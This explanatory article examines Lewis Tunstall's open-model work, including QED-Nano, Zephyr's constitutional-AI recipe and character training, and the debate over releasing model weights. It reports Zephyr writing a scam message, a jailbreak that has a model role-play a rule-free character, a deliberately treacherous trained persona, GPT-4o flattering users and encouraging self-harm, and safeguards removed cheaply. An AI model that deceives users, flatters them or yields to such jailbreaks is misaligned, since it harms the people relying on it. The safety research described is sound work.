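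The next stage was GRPO. Proofs have no final number for a program to check, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, write a marking scheme for each problem. Each scheme awards up to seven points for particular intermediate results and lists errors that lose points or earn no credit. During training, a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the schemes to mark sixteen attempts at each problem. Only 2 to 3% of problems had no successful attempt, so few groups of attempts were wasted.

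Training on very long proofs is unstable, so the team used a method called a reasoning cache. The model works on a problem for a while, and a summarizer condenses its progress. The model continues from the problem and the summary instead of rereading everything it has written. GRPO rewards the model for using the summaries well, which prepares it to keep improving a proof over many rounds.

A scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly, can then use this ability. The best one had the model write many proofs, merge random selections of them over several rounds, and pick a winner by comparing the final proofs in pairs. It used about two million tokens per problem, roughly 22 times as many as a single attempt. The scores below are percentages.

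| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-4B) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After SFT | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with scaffold | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

These results are impressive for such a small model, but on IMO-ProofBench nearly all the single-attempt improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-Math-V2. Reinforcement learning added half a point there, well within the margin of error, although it added ten points or more on the other two tests. Qu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the overlong answers that SFT had encouraged. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of attempts hit the length limit. Their main results also don't include a score for the SFT model with the scaffold, so we can't tell how much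 of the rise to 57% depended on the later training.

The recipe relies on other companies' models, much as Zephyr relied on GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes and also graded the finished proofs on both proof benchmarks. An experienced team member checked a sample by hand, agreed with most of the grades and found no clear sign that the model had learned to fool the grader, though Gemini graded one solution much higher than the reviewer thought it deserved. Qu and colleagues complain that DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the reward functions for DeepSeek-Math-V2, the model whose proofs they used. But they published the proofs, problems, marking schemes and code, so others can repeat the training without calling either model again.

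Closed systems have meanwhile moved from olympiad problems to research. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

### What other researchers did with the releases

OpenThoughts, a parallel effort to Open R1, also collected reasoning traces to train smaller models. Its first large dataset had 114,000 examples, according to Hugging Face's first project update, *Open-R1*. In the February comparison, its 7B model scored 89.6 on MATH-500, one point below Open R1's and two below DeepSeek's. The two teams got similar scores with different datasets, which is stronger evidence for distillation than either result alone. Tunstall welcomed work by multiple groups, telling Meyer that open source was "not a zero-sum thing".

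In October 2026, a study used QED-Nano to test whether a model can learn to do without its scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tried a simpler scaffold on the released model, using its prompts and 300 of its training problems with their marking schemes. They found no clear benefit with five to seven calls to the model per problem. The scaffold did help with 40 calls, but the full record of a run was about 1.4 million tokens, over five times the model's context window, so they could not train the model to imitate the process.

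The study would have been much harder with the weights alone, because the researchers used the published marking schemes to grade free-form proofs and the published difficulty ratings to choose suitable problems. They built on QED-Nano but did not repeat its training or check the 40% and 57% scores they quoted. Gai and Risteski work at Carnegie Mellon University, as do four of QED-Nano's authors, so this outside use is not as independent as it could be.

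The closest thing to an independent training run came from the company Pluralis. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri applied the recipe for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, to Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 1B. One researcher completed four stages in weeks on one machine with eight A100 chips. The model's score on a test of school arithmetic rose from about 2% to 34% after further training on reasoning data, barely changed during SFT and preference tuning, then reached 72% after reinforcement learning. For that last stage, Siri used a set of mathematics problems that Hugging Face had prepared for its unfinished work on step 2 of Open R1.

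This shows that the recipe can work on another company's model, but it was not an exact replication. Besides changing the starting model, Siri used different software for reinforcement learning. Because memory was limited, Siri also cut the maximum length of the preference examples from 24,576 tokens to 8,192 and discarded the longer ones. During preference training, the model's reasoning-mode score on difficult science questions fell from 27% to 21%. Siri warned that the missing examples might have distorted the results, so the drop can't be attributed to the original recipe.

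## Safety and open-weight models: what his position answers and what it leaves out

In a 2023 interview with Learning from Machine Learning, the host guessed that Tunstall was not an AI doomsayer. Tunstall joked that his "P doom", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, was "really high". He then placed himself between the extremes, moving between "center left" and "center right".

Tunstall was cautious partly because of a conversation with a chemist who had red-teamed GPT-4, testing how far it could help someone make dangerous substances. The chemist found that GPT-4 left out many steps. But it could suggest changes based on the results of an experiment, which Tunstall thought was closer to expert advice than to looking things up. He thought the danger depended partly on how much better models became at the natural sciences.

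He also worried about harm that nobody intends. He said that recommendation algorithms on social media had side effects on democracy, and that language models might become so much a part of society that they have similar effects. He therefore rejected effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, as "too extreme for me".

The two worries have different implications for openness. A model that gives expert advice on chemical weapons is more dangerous if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Unintended social effects depend much less on who holds the weights, and open models might help outsiders study those effects. Tunstall drew neither conclusion, and his answer did not address whether developers should withhold some weights or whether governments should regulate their release. The three faults he found with open weights in his May 2025 slides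 do not include misuse either.

### Zephyr and the scam message

In the introduction to the Zephyr paper, Tunstall and his colleagues on the H4 team (short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy") wrote that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and had not considered safety, including whether the model gave harmful or illegal advice. They left the problem for future work because suitable safety data was harder to put together when learning from the outputs of publicly available models.

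The paper's appendix shows the effect of this omission. When the team asked for a scam text message, the model wrote one both after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning. The second message offered a free iPhone in return for personal and bank details, then added a disclaimer that it was "intended for educational purposes only", which a scammer would simply delete. The team suggested that adding adversarial examples to the preference data would probably help.

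We can't tell from a single prompt how often Zephyr complied with such requests. But the team published the failure, and the recipe was public too, so anyone could try the suggested fix.

### Teaching a model to criticize itself

The team tried its own fix in February 2024. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, which Tunstall wrote with six colleagues, adapts an Anthropic method in which a model writes its own safety examples. This avoids the shortage of data that had limited Zephyr.

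The team used Mistral 7B Instruct, a helpful model with few safeguards, and took its prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. Each example took three steps:

1. The model answers a request such as how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, perhaps with real suggestions.
2. The program asks the model to criticize its answer against a written principle, for instance by considering whether the answer is illegal or dangerous.
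3. The program asks the model to rewrite the answer to remove whatever breaks the principle.

The team split about 42,600 examples evenly between supervised fine-tuning, where a new model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, and preference tuning, where it learns to prefer them to the originals. The team also mixed in ordinary chat data to keep the model helpful.

When critiquing its own answers, the model sometimes missed ones that broke a principle, and it tended to open its revisions with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". The team had to give the model worked examples to reduce this.

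To measure safety, the team gave each model ten harmful requests and counted how often it avoided an undesirable answer. They repeated the test with a jailbreak prompt that told the model to play a character free of all rules, then again with both the jailbreak and an instruction to behave safely.

| Model | Request alone | With jailbreak | With jailbreak and safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
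| Without self-critique data | 5/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| With self-critique data | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| With sarcastic self-critique data | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |

The recipe seems to have made a real difference, but ten requests are too few to measure it well. A model that fails one time in ten would still get a perfect score about a third of the time. The standard version also complied with half the requests under a well-known jailbreak. That result would not be good enough for an AI tutor for children, the example the team used to introduce the project.

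Adding some of the new data did not reduce helpfulness. The supervised model's MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38, a gain small enough to be noise. Hugging Face thought the new model had probably inherited some of Mistral 7B Instruct's ability.

The sarcastic version came from changing two of the principles so that the model would mock bad requests while refusing them. This shows an advantage of an open recipe, since anyone can read the principles, disagree with one (such as the rule against anything inappropriate for young children) and train a model on a different set. Someone with only the finished weights could see the refusals but would have to guess the rules behind them.

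Outsiders took up the recipe. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros (2025) describe using it to test alternative constitutions in a month, working four or five hours a week. The LessWrong post *contextual constitutional ai* describes building preference pairs in the same way. But the method may not work equally well on every model. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Menke and Tan tried self-critique on four small models that lacked safeguards. It clearly reduced harm in the Llama-based models, while the others struggled to recognize harmful answers.

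### Training a whole character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from refusals to a model's general manner and apparent values. Anthropic and OpenAI already shape their assistants' characters but have not fully disclosed how, so the team built an open version. The team included Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Zephyr, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

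For each character, the team wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger open model read the statements and answered prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without them. The team then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team used these for supervised fine-tuning.

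Maiya and colleagues gave 11 characters to each of three models with four to eight billion parameters. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier then predicted the intended character from the continuation. It scored 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. Without the final stage of training, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

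This test, with 500 prompts, is much larger than Hugging Face's. It shows that a character persists under pressure, but it doesn't count harmful answers, as Hugging Face's did. A model could keep a loving tone throughout a conversation and still give dangerous advice.

One of the 11 characters was malicious and gave advice that seemed helpful but misled the user. The same procedure that made a model caring could therefore make it treacherous. Maiya and colleagues restricted access to the malicious models' weights, but they published the training code and the written character descriptions. The restriction stops casual downloads but does much less to stop someone who can run the training.

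### The dispute over weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights after other people have copied them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

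Developers of open-weight models also can't monitor how people use them, and users can train away the safeguards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2's largest chat model for less than $200 of computing. Tunstall's self-critique recipe therefore helps developers who want a well-behaved model, but it can't stop users from making that model harmful.

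Some of the harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some longtime supporters of open software have also become worried. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig, who founded Creative Commons, compares releasing model weights to giving away a bomb that may be impossible to defuse.

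Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told TIME that the company can enforce community standards that keep harmful models from spreading. Tunstall may not share this view. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from a hosting site significantly hinders many casual misusers, but determined ones can still find copies elsewhere.

The case for open weights is partly about safety. Researchers outside a company can test a downloaded model for flaws in ways that an API does not allow, and Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety, though it accepts that users can remove safeguards cheaply. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify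 restrictions. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if their capabilities grew.

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. By that measure, Tunstall's own releases look fairly safe. Zephyr was a small chatbot built on a model that anyone could already download, and QED-Nano writes mathematical proofs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports him on such models, accepting that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. It supports his critics on more powerful models, because many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

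Developers also have options between keeping a model closed and releasing it to everyone at once. Casper and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary* likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Tunstall's spectrum has intermediate positions, but they describe what a developer shares and leave out who receives it and when.

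### What data and code add

Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from R1 needs its weights but not DeepSeek's training data, so publishing the recipe adds little to that danger. It does, however, help people improve other models. Siri used Hugging Face's SmolLM3 recipe to make a small Llama model far better at arithmetic, and an equally good recipe for hacking would help attackers as well as defenders.

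A complete recipe can also make withholding the weights pointless. Zephyr was so cheap to train that many people could have rebuilt it if the team had published everything except the weights. This is less of a concern for the largest models, because few organisations could afford to repeat their training.

On the other hand, secrecy about recipes makes safety research harder. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular open-weight language models for five kinds of safeguard, including removing dangerous material from the training data and testing whether users could tamper with the model. They did not test the safeguards themselves. DeepSeek's report on R1 mentioned none of the five. DeepSeek may have had safeguards it didn't report, but people who download R1 can't learn from the report what DeepSeek did to make it safe.

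Casper and colleagues conclude that openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights", will be essential to managing the risks of open models. They include a Hugging Face researcher, but also several people from safety organisations and the UK AI Security Institute. Their conclusion is close to Tunstall's complaint about R1, and it supports his demand for complete recipes on safety grounds, an argument his slides don't make.

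In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing the model's size, how its dataset was built or how it was trained. Both reasons are plausible, since these details could help rivals as well as people who want to misuse the model. But outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, and a company that mainly wants to protect its business has an incentive to emphasize safety.

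Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026, is a partial counterexample. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic shared this finding, which other developers can use, without releasing Claude's weights. But those developers can't repeat the experiment on the same models, so they must either trust the measurements or try the method on their own models.

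Tunstall's spectrum places sharing methods after sharing weights. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that a company can share useful safety methods without the weights, while DeepSeek did the reverse with R1. For a model that really could help someone make a weapon, it may be better to publish the safety methods and keep the weights private.

### Safeguards from before post-training

The best evidence that open-weight models can resist tampering comes from an earlier stage of training than the one Tunstall works on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned dangerous facts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then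 decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics but did just as well on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards came from post-training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied information.

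These results support both sides. They give developers a way to release weights with safeguards that are harder to remove, which weakens the argument that open models can't be made safer. But they also suggest that post-training, including the self-critique recipe, is poorly suited to safeguards that must survive tampering. Filtering won't replace post-training, though. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

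The experiment also supports the case for publishing recipes. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked. When a separate team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, the missing details made it hard to work out why filtering had succeeded in one case and failed in another. *Deep Ignorance* came with its models and code, so other researchers can investigate.

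But O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. They think getting good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, since even a fairly harmless collection of biology documents and test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. In this case, the data may be more dangerous to release than the weights or the code. Tunstall's definition of open source would still let a developer keep rejected documents private, since they never went into the model. But a developer who had trained a model on such documents would have to choose between full openness and safety.

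### How far open-weight models lag behind

The dispute becomes more urgent as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

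A short lag between closed and open-weight models supports Tunstall's case because independent researchers can study models nearly as capable as the best closed ones. On the question of danger, though, it supports his critics more. If a closed model becomes good enough to help with a serious attack, its developer can still block suspicious users or withdraw the model. An open-weight model may have the same ability a few months later, and its developer can do neither, so everyone else has only those months to prepare.

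According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards. GPT-4 made Tunstall worry in 2023 that models might become expert advisers in chemistry and biology. His position leaves open whether he would still want developers to publish the weights of a model with that expertise.
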